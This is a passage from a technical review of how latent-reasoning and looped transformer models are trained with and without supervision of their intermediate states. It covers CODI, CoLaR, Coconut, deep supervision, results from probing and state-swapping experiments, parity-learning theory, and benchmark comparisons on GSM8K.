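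*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both teacher and student in a single stage. The teacher learns to write out the reasoning and the answer, while the student gets only the question, produces six latent steps and then answers. A third loss trains the student's hidden states to match the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:".

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match

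L_match = (1/M) Σ |sg(h_teacher) − h_student|, summed over the model's M layers

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the teacher's vector is treated as fixed, so gradients from this loss flow only through the student. As in geometric compression, the target is an exact vector, but here the model itself produces it after reading the worked solution. The target changes during training and applies after the latent steps have finished. Any six latent steps satisfy the loss if they produce the right activations at the colon.

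Shen and colleagues drop the last written step from the teacher's training text. In the running example, the teacher would otherwise read "2 × 5 + 1 → 1" just before the colon and could copy the 1. Its activations at the colon would then contain little information about the reasoning, and the student would learn to match a copying operation. With the step removed, the teacher has to compute the 1 from the 2 itself. When they kept the last step, accuracy on word problems fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. After training, the model runs in student mode.

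CoLaR, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, ignores the boundaries between steps. It cuts the written reasoning into groups of c consecutive tokens and turns each group into one target:

e = (sum of the c token embeddings) / √c

For the three tokens in the example this gives (3, 3)/√3, or about (1.7, 1.7), where the plain average gave (1, 1). Averaging unrelated vectors shrinks their spread, and dividing by √c keeps it close to what the model is used to seeing as input. A small network called the latent head then predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for the next compressed embedding. Up to a constant, the loss for each entry is the usual one for a normal distribution:

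L_latent = (e − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

Tan and colleagues found that this fits simpler datasets poorly, and they also tried squared error plus a bonus for larger spreads. A further loss trains the model to predict a randomly chosen token from each group. They draw c, which sets the amount of compression, at random at each training step so that users can choose it later.

After training, the model still uses the latent head to sample the next vector, which it then takes as input. The constraint therefore applies to this input vector, while the hidden state behind it can vary as much as the head allows. Tan and colleagues can then add a round of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, so that the model isn't limited to what it can learn by imitating written solutions.

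*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classes Coconut and CODI as weak supervision and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strong. The division is fair as a ranking of how directly the loss reaches each latent step, but it doesn't show whether the target is the quantity one wanted at that step.

### Deep supervision is a different thing

Two much-discussed puzzle-solving networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, use *deep supervision*. In a sense this gives their intermediate states targets, but every target is the final answer.

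The network runs in segments, passing its hidden state from one to the next, and outputs a full answer after each. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gives the loss for segment i as

L_i = ℓ(ŷ_i, y)

where ŷ_i is the answer after that segment and y is the correct one. There is no index on y because it never changes. On the running example, three segments would get the targets 1, 1 and 1, where intermediate-state supervision would use 3, 2 and 1. A network that worked through the multiplications one per segment would pay a penalty in the first two segments for not having finished yet. If anything, the loss favours finding a faster route.

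The aim is to train a very deep computation cheaply. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) writes the handover between segments as

h_0(j) = sg(h_T(j − 1))

so segment j starts from the final state of the segment before it, but no gradient crosses the boundary. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) goes further and sends the gradient through only the last update of each module within a segment. *Less is More* (2025), the Tiny Recursive Model paper, calculates that the earlier model can reach an effective depth of 384 layers this way. Even the signal that tells the network when to stop comes from the answer: in the code printed in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), its target is whether the current output equals the true one.

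Under this report's definitions, deep supervision is outcome-only training applied many times, so its success is not evidence for giving networks intermediate targets.

| Method | Target at step 2 of the example | Source of the target | Removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, CLRS hints | The number 2 | A run of the algorithm | The readout, unless its output feeds back |
| Geometric compression | The vector (1, 1) | Embeddings of the written step | Nothing |
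| SIM-CoT | The text "3 × 7 + 1 → 2" | A written solution | The auxiliary decoder |
| Coconut | None, only the text still to come | A written solution | Nothing |
| CODI | None, only the state before the answer | The same model reading the solution | The teacher's task |
| CoLaR | Compressed groups of tokens | A written solution | Nothing |
| Deep supervision | The answer, 1 | The answer key | Nothing |

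### Layers, steps and weights

The choice of layer often depends on what the network does with the state. Coconut and SIM-CoT use the last layer's state because they feed that vector back into the network. CODI matches every layer, but at only one position. In a looped transformer, the states can be read on every pass or only at the end. Fan and colleagues tried both on a three-billion-parameter model. With the model's own output layer, reading only at the end was slightly better (70.0% accuracy against 68.2%). With an auxiliary decoder, reading on every pass was better (69.9% against 68.4%), perhaps because the decoder lengthens the path back to the early states and frequent readings shorten it. Both gaps are too small to support a general rule.

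The number of latent steps matters more. Shen and colleagues got their best results with six, and think this reflects the length of typical solutions in their data. Too few can't hold the reasoning, and extra ones make training harder. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Coconut improved up to four latent steps, then collapsed to 12.5% accuracy with five. The latent steps had become nearly identical and held mostly numbers, and had lost the plus and minus signs. One hidden state per written step may also be too few. When Fan and colleagues cut each block from 25 hidden states to one, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 49.7%.

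At test time, Veličković and colleagues run CLRS models for as many steps as the true algorithm took, so the models don't have to determine when to stop. They note that a separate stopping network could remove the need for this step count.

A loss weight is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the loss. Shen and colleagues set γ to 1 for GPT-2 but to 20 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, because the matching loss was much smaller for Llama. They also divide each layer's activations by their spread, so that layers with large values don't dominate. Whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens can change the effective weight as much as changing λ does, so a λ of 1 in two papers may describe quite different amounts of supervision.

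### Teacher forcing or free running

When a network's predictions become its next inputs, training can supply either the true values (teacher forcing) or the network's own (free running). Veličković and colleagues supplied the true values half the time, because training could become unstable without them. At test time a network has only its own predictions, so teacher forcing may teach it to rely too heavily on its inputs. After making training more stable in other ways, Ibarz and colleagues dropped teacher forcing. Restoring it made sorting much worse, though it helped with one string-matching task. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) also trains without it.

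Ibarz and colleagues also changed how the model passes hints from one step to the next. Earlier models turned most predicted hints into a hard choice, such as "2", before feeding them back in, which blocks the gradient. Their model passes on the probabilities instead, so the gradient from an error at step 3 can correct the hint predicted at step 2.

Free running can penalise the network for applying the rule correctly. Suppose the network in the running example predicts 4 instead of 3 after the first step. The rule then gives 4 × 7 + 1 = 29, so the next state should be 9, but the target from the reference trajectory is still 2. The loss therefore favours getting back to 2 some other way, perhaps by recomputing from the original inputs, which CLRS models receive again at every step. This may make the network more robust, but it isn't the intended transition rule. Teacher forcing avoids the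 conflict by starting each step from the correct state, but the network never trains on its own mistakes.

Latent reasoning methods also differ on this. CoLaR trains on the true compressed embeddings, so it can process a whole solution in parallel. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT generate their latent steps one after another in training, as they do in use. In CODI, the first latent step therefore gets its gradient from six or more steps away, which Shen and colleagues list as a limitation.

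### When there is no reference trajectory

Language-model researchers usually take target trajectories from written solutions. Several of these methods train on GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8K expanded to 385,000 problems by prompting GPT-4, whose solutions contain only arithmetic expressions. The intermediate states treated as correct therefore represent only one possible route to each answer, written by another model.

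Someone has to write the hints for an algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, object that this takes careful work for each algorithm and that different architectures may need different hints. Writing hints is impractical for some problems. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of NP-hard problems, which have no known fast exact algorithm.

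Rodionov and Prokhorenkova propose two substitutes. The first still decodes hints and feeds them back but removes the hint loss, so the decoded values no longer have to match the hints. This separates the extra computation that hints add at each step from the extra targets they provide, which people tend to lump together.

Their second idea is to supervise which inputs should share a trajectory, without specifying the trajectory. Any comparison-based sorting method treats 5, 2, 4 and 9, 1, 6 identically, because the numbers in both lists have the same relative order. A *contrastive* loss can pull the network's states for the two lists together at every step. In the running example, changing the first multiplier from 3 to 13 leaves every state unchanged, so those two problems would make a suitable pair.

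The pairs have to share the whole trajectory, not just the answer. With the multipliers 3, 7 and 5, a start of 2 also ends at 1, but through 7 and 0. Pulling this problem's states towards those of the original would teach the network to ignore everything except whether a number is odd or even. Whoever chooses the pairs still needs to know a fair amount about the procedure the network is supposed to learn.

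## What do networks trained only on answers compute on the way?

Supervising intermediate states is worthwhile only if training on answers alone fails to produce good ones, and sometimes it succeeds. Small looped transformers trained only on answers can learn to carry a running state from step to step, and replacing that state changes the later steps as expected if the network is following the intended procedure. But this depends a lot on the architecture and the task.

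The most detailed evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained looped transformers with a loss on only the final state. They used three kinds of task: the multiplication task from the running example, a version that replaces the multiplications with lookup tables, and walks through a graph in which each step follows a named relation from one entity to the next.

### Two ways to carry a state

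They compared two designs, MR-Loop and DR-Loop. MR-Loop adds the original input back in on every pass, runs one pass per input item, and answers at a marker after the input. DR-Loop receives the input once, trains with a random number of passes between two and eight, and answers at a padding position at the end. The designs differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

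The closest analysis used the graph task. Training inputs had at most 12 items (a starting entity and 11 relations), so the networks never trained on more than 11 steps.

MR-Loop stores the current entity at the end marker. On each pass, the marker's attention moves to the next relation, and the network applies that relation to the stored entity. On 14-step inputs, the network's own output layer recovered the correct entity from the marker after every pass.

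DR-Loop stores each entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the computation moves along the sequence by one or two positions per pass. If each design followed its usual pattern on the running example, MR-Loop would hold 3, then 2, then 1 at its marker, while DR-Loop would store 3 at the first multiplier, 2 at the second and 1 at the third.

To test whether the marker's hidden state supplies the entity in MR-Loop, Liang and colleagues replaced that state with the one from a different walk at the same pass and left the relations unchanged. If it does, the network should apply the original walk's next relation to the other walk's entity. It did so every time at step 5 and 95.2% of the time at step 14, three steps beyond anything in training.

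One DR-Loop experiment replaced the state at position 5 with one from a walk that had a different start but the same relations. The entity at position 6 switched to the other walk's entity in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer, eight steps later, switched in 73.4%. Without any swap, the network got 85.9% of these problems right. A swap at position 12 changed the next entity in only 56% of cases, partly because swapping is itself disruptive. Even when both walks had reached the same entity by step 12, the swap cut the probability of the correct next entity from 0.745 to 0.344. When the entities differed, the probability fell to 0.038.

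*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner and very strong evidence that a network causally uses its intermediate states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained looped transformers to follow a small state machine, with its rules written in the input, for up to 32 steps. When they replaced one vector at step 8 with the one from another input, the model followed the other input's path for all 24 remaining steps without error. This happened in all 237 test pairs and in each of ten models.

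Neither graph-task mechanism works on arbitrarily long inputs. MR-Loop's accuracy fell to 70.3% at length 20 and 1.6% at length 30, as errors accumulated and the network rarely recovered from them.

### Help from shorter problems and repeated layers

Training on problems of many lengths gave these networks some help in learning the intermediate states, because the answer to a short problem is an intermediate state of a longer one. If the running example stopped after its first multiplier, its answer would be 3, which is the first state of the full problem.

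Zhou and colleagues point out that in their architecture this comes close to supervising the intermediate states directly. No position receives information from later positions, so the first k positions compute the same thing whether the input stops there or continues. A k-step problem therefore trains position k, after k passes, for every longer problem that begins the same way. This applies less directly to MR-Loop because its end marker receives information from the whole input, but its training also started with short inputs and kept mixing them in. Training only on long problems would not provide this help.

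Repeated layers also seem to matter. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a cycle of 16 nodes for up to 15 steps, with the links listed in the prompt. They compared a block of four layers looped eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. In the looped model, simple readouts recovered successive nodes along the path, a few layers apart, and swaps confirmed that the model used them.

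The ordinary transformer solved the task in four of five runs once the researchers lowered its learning rate, but it did not show the same gradual trajectory as the other architecture, despite having the same data and the same kind of loss. On four-step problems, no node beyond the start was decodable in the first 25 layers, and all three intermediate nodes and the answer became decodable between layers 26 and 30. The readouts covered only the position just before the answer, so the nodes may have been present at other positions in earlier layers. Adding a loss on the model's normal output at layers 8, 16 and 24, a form of deep supervision, made the nodes appear gradually in the ordinary transformer too.

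### Decodable but unusable

The successful swaps used states from the right moment, and timing matters a great deal. In DR-Loop, Liang and colleagues took the hidden state for the entity at step 2, copied it to position 5, and checked whether the network applied the sixth relation to it. Their score is the average probability of the resulting entity at the later pass where it was highest.

The figures given earlier come from this test. A state taken when the entity first became decodable scored 0.650, while the state at the same position five passes later scored 0.038, although the entity was still decodable 96.9% of the time. Adding a fixed direction repaired this "aged" state, and subtracting the same direction from the fresh state lowered its score to 0.031. In a second network, trained separately on a different graph, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.050, even though the entity was decodable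 from the aged state every time.

MR-Loop similarly marks the relations it has already used. When the researchers gave the next relation the state it would normally have two passes after use, the network skipped it, and accuracy on that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding directions estimated at earlier positions restored accuracy to 93.8%, while random directions of the same size had no effect.

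A state can also be too new for later steps to use. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position as soon as its answer became decodable, final accuracy fell from 100% to about 6%, even in models that normally kept their final answers through many extra passes. Freezing four passes later did no harm. In their swap experiment, the replaced state kept changing after the swap, and the later steps apparently need what it changes into.

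This complicates intermediate-state supervision. A loss on a readout is low when the state is decodable, so the aged state would incur almost no loss. According to *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), even a loss on every pass can leave the size of the hidden state uncontrolled, and fresh and aged states differ in size as well as direction.

A network can lose its final answer too if it was never trained to keep it. Zhou and colleagues trained models to answer 32-step problems after exactly 32 passes. The models were always right at that point, but their accuracy fell to 61% one pass later and 22% after 64 passes. Varying the number of passes during training helped, with no labels beyond the final answers. Models trained this way were right 86% of the time after 64 passes, compared with 30% for models trained with the same average number of passes but no variation.

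The same thing may happen in Huginn, a much larger looped language model whose training also varies the number of passes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that applying Huginn's output layer to its states at every depth recovers the model's next word at 15–25% of positions. This is probably because varying the number of passes applies the loss to states at many depths. But the next word is the model's output, so recovering it is little evidence of whether Huginn forms intermediate reasoning steps.

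### When a task lets states merge

In the graph task, a network largely has to keep track of which entity it has reached, because each relation sends different entities to different entities and confusing two of them at any step leads to a wrong answer. The running example constrains the network much less. With M = 10, the multipliers 3, 7 and 5 turn a start s into the remainder of 5s + 1 after dividing by 10. With M = 11, they give the remainder of 6s + 8 after dividing by 11.

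| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, M = 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | – |
| Answer, M = 11 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The M = 10 row shows the odd-or-even shortcut described earlier, in which one bit replaces a ten-valued state. With M = 11, each starting value leads to a different answer, so the network has to distinguish all eleven.

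Liang and Pan prove a rule for when this happens. Multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and M. The multipliers 3 and 7 share no factor with 10, so they merge no states, while 5 merges states in groups of five and leaves two. If a 2 came next, those two would merge, and the answer would be 3 whatever the starting state. Liang and Pan call tasks of this kind compressible.

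With M = 50 and multipliers drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge some states. On average, fewer than one multiplier follows the last one that merges states, so a network that can see the whole input, as MR-Loop's can at the end marker, needs rather little information about the early states.

The results mostly follow this pattern. Liang and colleagues found that MR-Loop generalised to longer inputs for all five composite moduli they tried (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50), but for only one of the three primes (11, not 19 or 29). DR-Loop failed on all three primes and on 50. When MR-Loop succeeded with M = 11, most of the intended trajectory was decodable, but with M = 50 the early states were only weakly decodable.

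This is what we would expect if the network keeps only the information that still affects the answer after the later multipliers are applied. It isn't proof, because the network could still hold the full state in a form the output layer can't decode. These networks can also learn some tasks without mergers. MR-Loop succeeded on all six versions of the graph task and on lookup tables that merged nothing.

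### Compressible tasks and CODI

Liang and Pan found a similar split between prime and composite moduli in CODI, which trains a student with six latent steps alongside a teacher that writes its steps out. They compared CODI with a model that writes out its steps and with an ordinary transformer trained only on answers. The scores below are averages over all sequence lengths up to 32.

| M | Factors | Written steps | Answers only | CODI |
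|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100.0% | 45.6% | 91.1% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 100.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 100.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| 41 | prime | 100.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 43 | prime | 28.7% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| 47 | prime | 90.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |

The composite moduli vary a lot in difficulty, and mergers explain much of the variation. Knowing a number modulo 46 means knowing whether it is odd or even and its remainder after division by 23. Only one of the 45 possible multipliers, 23 itself, erases that remainder, so 46 is nearly as hard as a prime. But with 48, about a third of the multipliers erase the remainder after division by 3, and the even ones gradually erase the rest.

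With M = 50, CODI formed the intermediate states on problems of two or three steps. On problems of four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate states could be decoded. With M = 41, the researchers found no reliable trajectory even on two-step problems.

CODI's late states do not come from outcome-only training, though. They were still decodable when the researchers removed the loss that matches the student to the teacher, but they disappeared when the researchers also removed the teacher's loss, leaving only the loss on the student's answer. The teacher and student share the same weights, so learning to write out the steps had apparently shaped the hidden states.

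Without that help, whether an ordinary transformer forms a clear sequence of intermediate states can depend on its depth. On five-step problems, a three-layer version trained only on answers had a clear sequence, while a five-layer version had almost none.

To check that mergers were responsible and not something peculiar to prime numbers, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplications with lookup tables and varied how many of the tables merged states. On five-step problems, CODI showed the full trajectory when every table merged states, only the late states when some did, and no trajectory when none did. The most compressible task therefore produced the fullest trajectory, which doesn't quite fit a simple shortcut explanation. Mergers also make a task easier, so the model may have enough capacity to follow every step instead of taking the shortcut that compression allows.

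### States that appear without being needed

Outcome-only training can also leave the intended quantities lying around unused. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing gives 15.9 and the answer is 15. The networks got 99.83% of test problems right. Simple readouts at the position holding D recovered B^D almost perfectly and N / B^D nearly as well, as if the network were working through the formula.

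The swaps, however, showed that the answer positions received only D from D's position, not N / B^D. The researchers replaced the information sent along this route with information from another problem. If it had included N / B^D, a different N or B should have changed the answer, but neither ever did. A different D changed it to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. Some of the intermediate quantities were almost as decodable before training as after it, which is a good reason to run readouts on an untrained network as well.

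Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found something similar in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which is trained only on final answers. Readouts recovered facts about the puzzle, such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they relied on did no more damage than removing random ones. Blanking the model's entire high-level state did real damage on Sudoku, so the model uses that state even if it doesn't need those particular directions.

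The evidence for large language models is less complete, because the correct intermediate states are seldom known. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in these models, describes cases where a model links the subject of a question directly to the answer and skips the intermediate fact. In one set of tests, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed these links.

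### How much is left to improve?

Outcome-only training is a fairly strong baseline for a looped network trained on both short and long problems. If the task also keeps all its states distinct, success on longer inputs is decent evidence that the network carries something close to the intended state. That success is not guaranteed, as the results for moduli 19 and 29 show, and a target for each step might help most on tasks like these.

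On compressible tasks, by contrast, the network may already get the right answers, and it may lack some of the reference's intermediate states because the answer doesn't depend on them. Forcing it to represent those states could make its trajectory match the reference without improving its accuracy, and could even use up capacity it needs for something else.

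## Does supervising intermediate states make multi-step tasks easier to learn?

The looped networks in the previous section learned multi-step tasks from answers alone when their training included short problems. Without short problems, training on answers alone can fail completely, while supervising the intermediate steps can make the same task easy. The benefit is smaller on word problems, and a badly chosen target can remove much of it.

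### Why answers can be nearly useless

The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit flips the parity, so if the bits are random, knowing 19 of them doesn't help predict it. Any rule that uses only some of the bits is therefore right just half the time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small changes that each lower the loss a little, so it does very badly on parity, where there is no partly correct rule to find first.

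The task is harder still if the network also has to discover which bits count. Suppose each input has 40 bits and the answer is the parity of a fixed but unknown 20 of them. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20, and over random inputs the parities for any two choices are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any other signal with all these parities therefore add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is at most about 1/√(138 billion), or 0.000003. With a squared-error loss, the correct answers affect the gradient only through correlations like these. Sampling noise with n examples is about 1/√n, so it would take more than 100 billion examples to distinguish the gradient's dependence on the right 20 bits from noise.

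The training data can also include labels for the running parity, which for the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit, so 20 bits take 19 two-input steps. The network still has to find the next bit that counts, but it has at most 40 candidates at each step.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved this contrast for parity over half of the d input bits. Earlier theory had mostly shown cases where learning is impossible without intermediate supervision, and they wanted to show that supervision makes it possible. They proved that a simple network trained with the intermediate labels can reach any desired error in a number of gradient updates polynomial in d, whereas without the labels the error almost always stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows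 exponentially. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the result to a one-layer transformer, which needs only one gradient update if training supplies the correct running parities at each step.

The idea is older than these proofs. In *Knowledge Matters* (2013), Gulcehre and Bengio designed a task in which a network had to say whether three Tetris-like shapes in a small image were all the same. Every standard method they tried failed to learn it, but a two-part network succeeded when given guidance about intermediate concepts. However, Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task with 100% accuracy using a generic model. So a failure to learn from answers may only reflect the limits of the models tried. The parity argument is stronger because it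 applies to gradient training in general.

### The answers may already contain the information

A separate question is how many examples a learner would need if computing time were free. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a learner that must discover one rule for writing the next token, which it then applies T times. Each training example shows either the last token or the whole chain. With the whole chain, the number of examples needed is at most

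(c/ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where ε is the allowed error rate and δ the allowed chance of failure. The constant c depends on how complicated the possible rules are, and can be very large, but the length T appears nowhere. From answers alone, the number can grow with T at almost any rate up to linear, depending on the kind of rule.

Linear growth is a lot less than exponential. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a general limit on the disadvantage, for chains of M steps:

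m_answers(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + m_steps(ε/24))

Here m is the number of examples needed with each kind of supervision. For 20 steps and an error rate of 10%, the factor in front is 8,000, so the guarantee is loose. In the proof, the learner takes some problems without their steps, fills the steps in every possible way, and trains a step-supervised model on each version. It then picks the model that best predicts the answers to new problems. With yes-or-no tokens, even ten problems of 20 steps give about 10^60 versions.

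The answers contain most of the information the learner needs, and the step labels spare it an infeasible search. Parity is another example. Picking one of 138 billion subsets takes about 37 bits of information, so a few dozen examples are enough in principle. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations, but gradient descent can't. For the same reason, the theorem by Jia and colleagues that outcome feedback needs only modestly more data doesn't guarantee that a network can learn efficiently from outcomes alone.

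Step labels don't always add information beyond the answer. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a ratio for how much more informative a step-labelled example is than an answer-only one. Suppose a wrong rule produces a wrong answer on 1% of problems but a wrong step on 20%. An example with steps is then about 20 times as likely to expose the rule. If the steps are wrong only when the answer is wrong, labelling them adds no information.

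All these learners can write out their steps and read them back. For hidden states, the important question is whether the learners can still do the task without the written steps.

### Taking the steps away again

It often does, at least on familiar inputs. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained transformers to simulate semiautomata, which are machines with a few states and a rule for moving between them. Most were counters that add each input to the state and keep the remainder:

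q(t+1) = (q(t) + σ(t+1)) mod n

Here q is the state and σ is the input. The main networks had four layers, and the tasks took 15, 20 or 25 steps. The team ran every set-up 30 times and counted a run as successful if it solved over 95% of the test problems. Runs tended to either solve the task or stay at chance.

Training on the final state alone failed for these ordinary transformers, which had neither the repeated layers nor the short problems that helped the looped networks. Training with every state written out succeeded. The third method started with written states, then removed them from the training text one by one, earliest first, until the model answered immediately. This often worked, even for a machine whose result depends on the order of its inputs, and occasionally worked with a single-layer network.

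The resulting networks probably don't run through the steps they used to write one layer at a time, because at a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, and 25-layer models did poorly on a 25-step counter. On test sequences with unusually skewed totals, models that wrote their steps did almost as well as on typical sequences, while models that no longer wrote them succeeded much less often. In two runs that Tsilivis and colleagues plotted, accuracy on the skewed sequences fell as the models wrote fewer steps.

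Counters with a prime modulus were harder, so 11 and 13 gave more trouble than 14, 15 and 16. Merging states was the reason for the difference in the multiplication task, but it can't be the reason here because adding a number never merges two states. The team conjectures that a network can split a composite counter into smaller ones. To count modulo 15, it can track the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 and combine them at the end. They prove that this needs a layer width that grows with 3 + 5 = 8, compared with 11 for a counter modulo 11.

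They also prove that removing steps can work for parity. Their simplified one-layer network adds up the input bits with learned weights and outputs whether the total is odd, so it needs a weight of 1 on each bit that counts and 0 on the rest. After the first stage, it can output the first running parity directly. When the next step is deleted, the network has to output a parity with one more bit, so only one more weight has to change. This is a good explanation of why gradual removal helps, though the network had the odd-or-even function built in and only had to learn which bits count.

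Gradual removal isn't essential. In another experiment, a small ordinary network received 25 bits, 12 of which determined the correct label, along with 11 running parities as extra inputs. Ten per cent of the training labels were wrong. Training without the extra inputs failed. Blanking them out one at a time worked, and so did training on a random mixture of examples with different numbers of extra inputs blanked out. The mixture also worked for counters, and produced a single model that could either answer directly or write out its steps.

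### Latent steps in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison on word problems. They used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, and GSM8k-Aug, the expanded set of grade-school problems described earlier. Their staged method, taken from Coconut, replaces some written steps with latent ones while the model keeps writing the rest.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
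| No reasoning steps | 18.7% |
| Latent steps, answers only | 18.3% |
| Latent steps added gradually, answers only | 18.7% |
| Answers only, plus distance to embeddings | 13.1% |
| Answers only, plus reconstruction | 18.2% |
| Staged supervision | 31.2% |
| Staged supervision without optimiser resets | 24.7% |
| Staged, plus distance to embeddings | 23.2% |
| Staged, plus reconstruction | 34.9% |
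| Staged, plus reconstruction, two latent steps per written step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

A model with six latent steps trained only on answers did no better than one with no steps, even though every model in the table started from a copy of GPT-2 already trained on written solutions. Staged supervision closed about half the gap between no steps and written steps. Reconstruction, where a decoder must write out each step from its latent step, closed more of it. Its 39.1% result is partly due to using more latent steps. Reconstruction added 3.7 points with one latent step per written step, and doubling the number of latent steps added another 4.2.

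To see why training on answers alone failed, the team measured the size of the answer loss's gradient at each latent step, ‖∂L_answer/∂L_t‖. Nearly all of the gradient was on the first of the six latent steps. The loss on held-out problems fell at first and later rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that the later steps get too little signal to learn anything useful. This is plausible, but the gradients would also be small if the model had already found a way to answer without those steps, so they may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

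Resetting the optimiser at each stage accounted for 6.5 of the 12.5 points that staged supervision gained over no steps. A training detail that many people would leave out of a summary can thus account for about half of a supervision method's benefit. With resets, the gradients spiked whenever a new latent step was added, and these spikes largely disappeared without resets.

### Would any extra signal do?

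The answer-only variants in the table count against the idea that intermediate targets help simply by giving the network more to learn from, whatever their content. Adding latent steps gradually, without the written steps around them, gave 18.7%, so the gradual schedule alone does not help. A distance loss made the results worse.

The reconstruction result is more surprising because accuracy didn't change even though every latent step was supervised directly, with the correct written steps as targets. The first latent step still dominated the gradient of the answer. Chen and colleagues think the network stored enough information in each latent step for the decoder to reconstruct the written steps, but kept computing its answer in another way. This resembles the earlier hypothetical network that stored the full number but computed its answer from whether numbers were odd or even.

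The same reconstruction loss started to help once staged supervision was added, seemingly because the model then needed its latent steps to write the rest of the solution.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that accuracy is bounded by how much of the written reasoning one can recover from the latent steps. To measure this, they trained a separate decoder on each model's frozen latent steps. Models trained with reconstruction did best, which isn't too surprising because they had been trained on almost the same task. But the model trained with staged supervision and a distance loss doesn't fit the argument. In a check with two smaller decoders, the written reasoning was harder to recover from its steps than from any other model's, yet its 23.2% accuracy was higher than that of every answer-only model.

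The main comparison also covers just one small model and one dataset. In a follow-up with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, latent steps trained on answers scored 33.8%, no steps 33.0% and written steps 60.2%, so the failure isn't limited to GPT-2. The follow-up didn't include staged supervision. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, staged supervision reached 97.4%, compared with 80.8% for written steps and 78.6% for answer-trained latent steps. Latent reasoning did much better here than on the word problems, which suggests the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task.

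### Why rigid targets can do harm

Adding the distance loss to staged supervision cut accuracy from 31.2% to 23.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to both the information lost in averaging the embeddings and the difficulty of training the network to match the target vectors. Their test described earlier points mostly to the second cause, because the model with perfect target vectors did almost as well as one that wrote its steps.

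One reason is that squared distance weights every direction equally. A GPT-2 hidden state has 768 entries, and the next step may depend on only a few particular combinations of them. The network can produce a state that is close to the target overall but wrong in those combinations. In the two-entry example from earlier, the state nearer to the target read out as the wrong number.

A latent step also has to both represent its own step and serve as the next input. Matching it to a fixed vector leaves it no freedom to adjust to the second role, whereas reconstruction leaves it some. Both losses had a weight λ of 1, so a smaller weight on matching the embeddings might have done less harm. Matching vectors is not always a mistake, since CODI does it at a single position and works quite well.

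### Do the gains hold up in larger models?

The gains from supervising intermediate states hold in models with up to eight billion parameters, though their size depends on the baseline. Wei and colleagues added their reconstruction method, SIM-CoT, to both Coconut and CODI. Fan and colleagues used LOTUS, their looped model in which each hidden state must decode into one token of a written step. All figures are percentage accuracy on GSM8K test problems.

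| Model | No steps | Coconut | Coconut + SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 1B | 28.8 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3B | 38.3 | – | – | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
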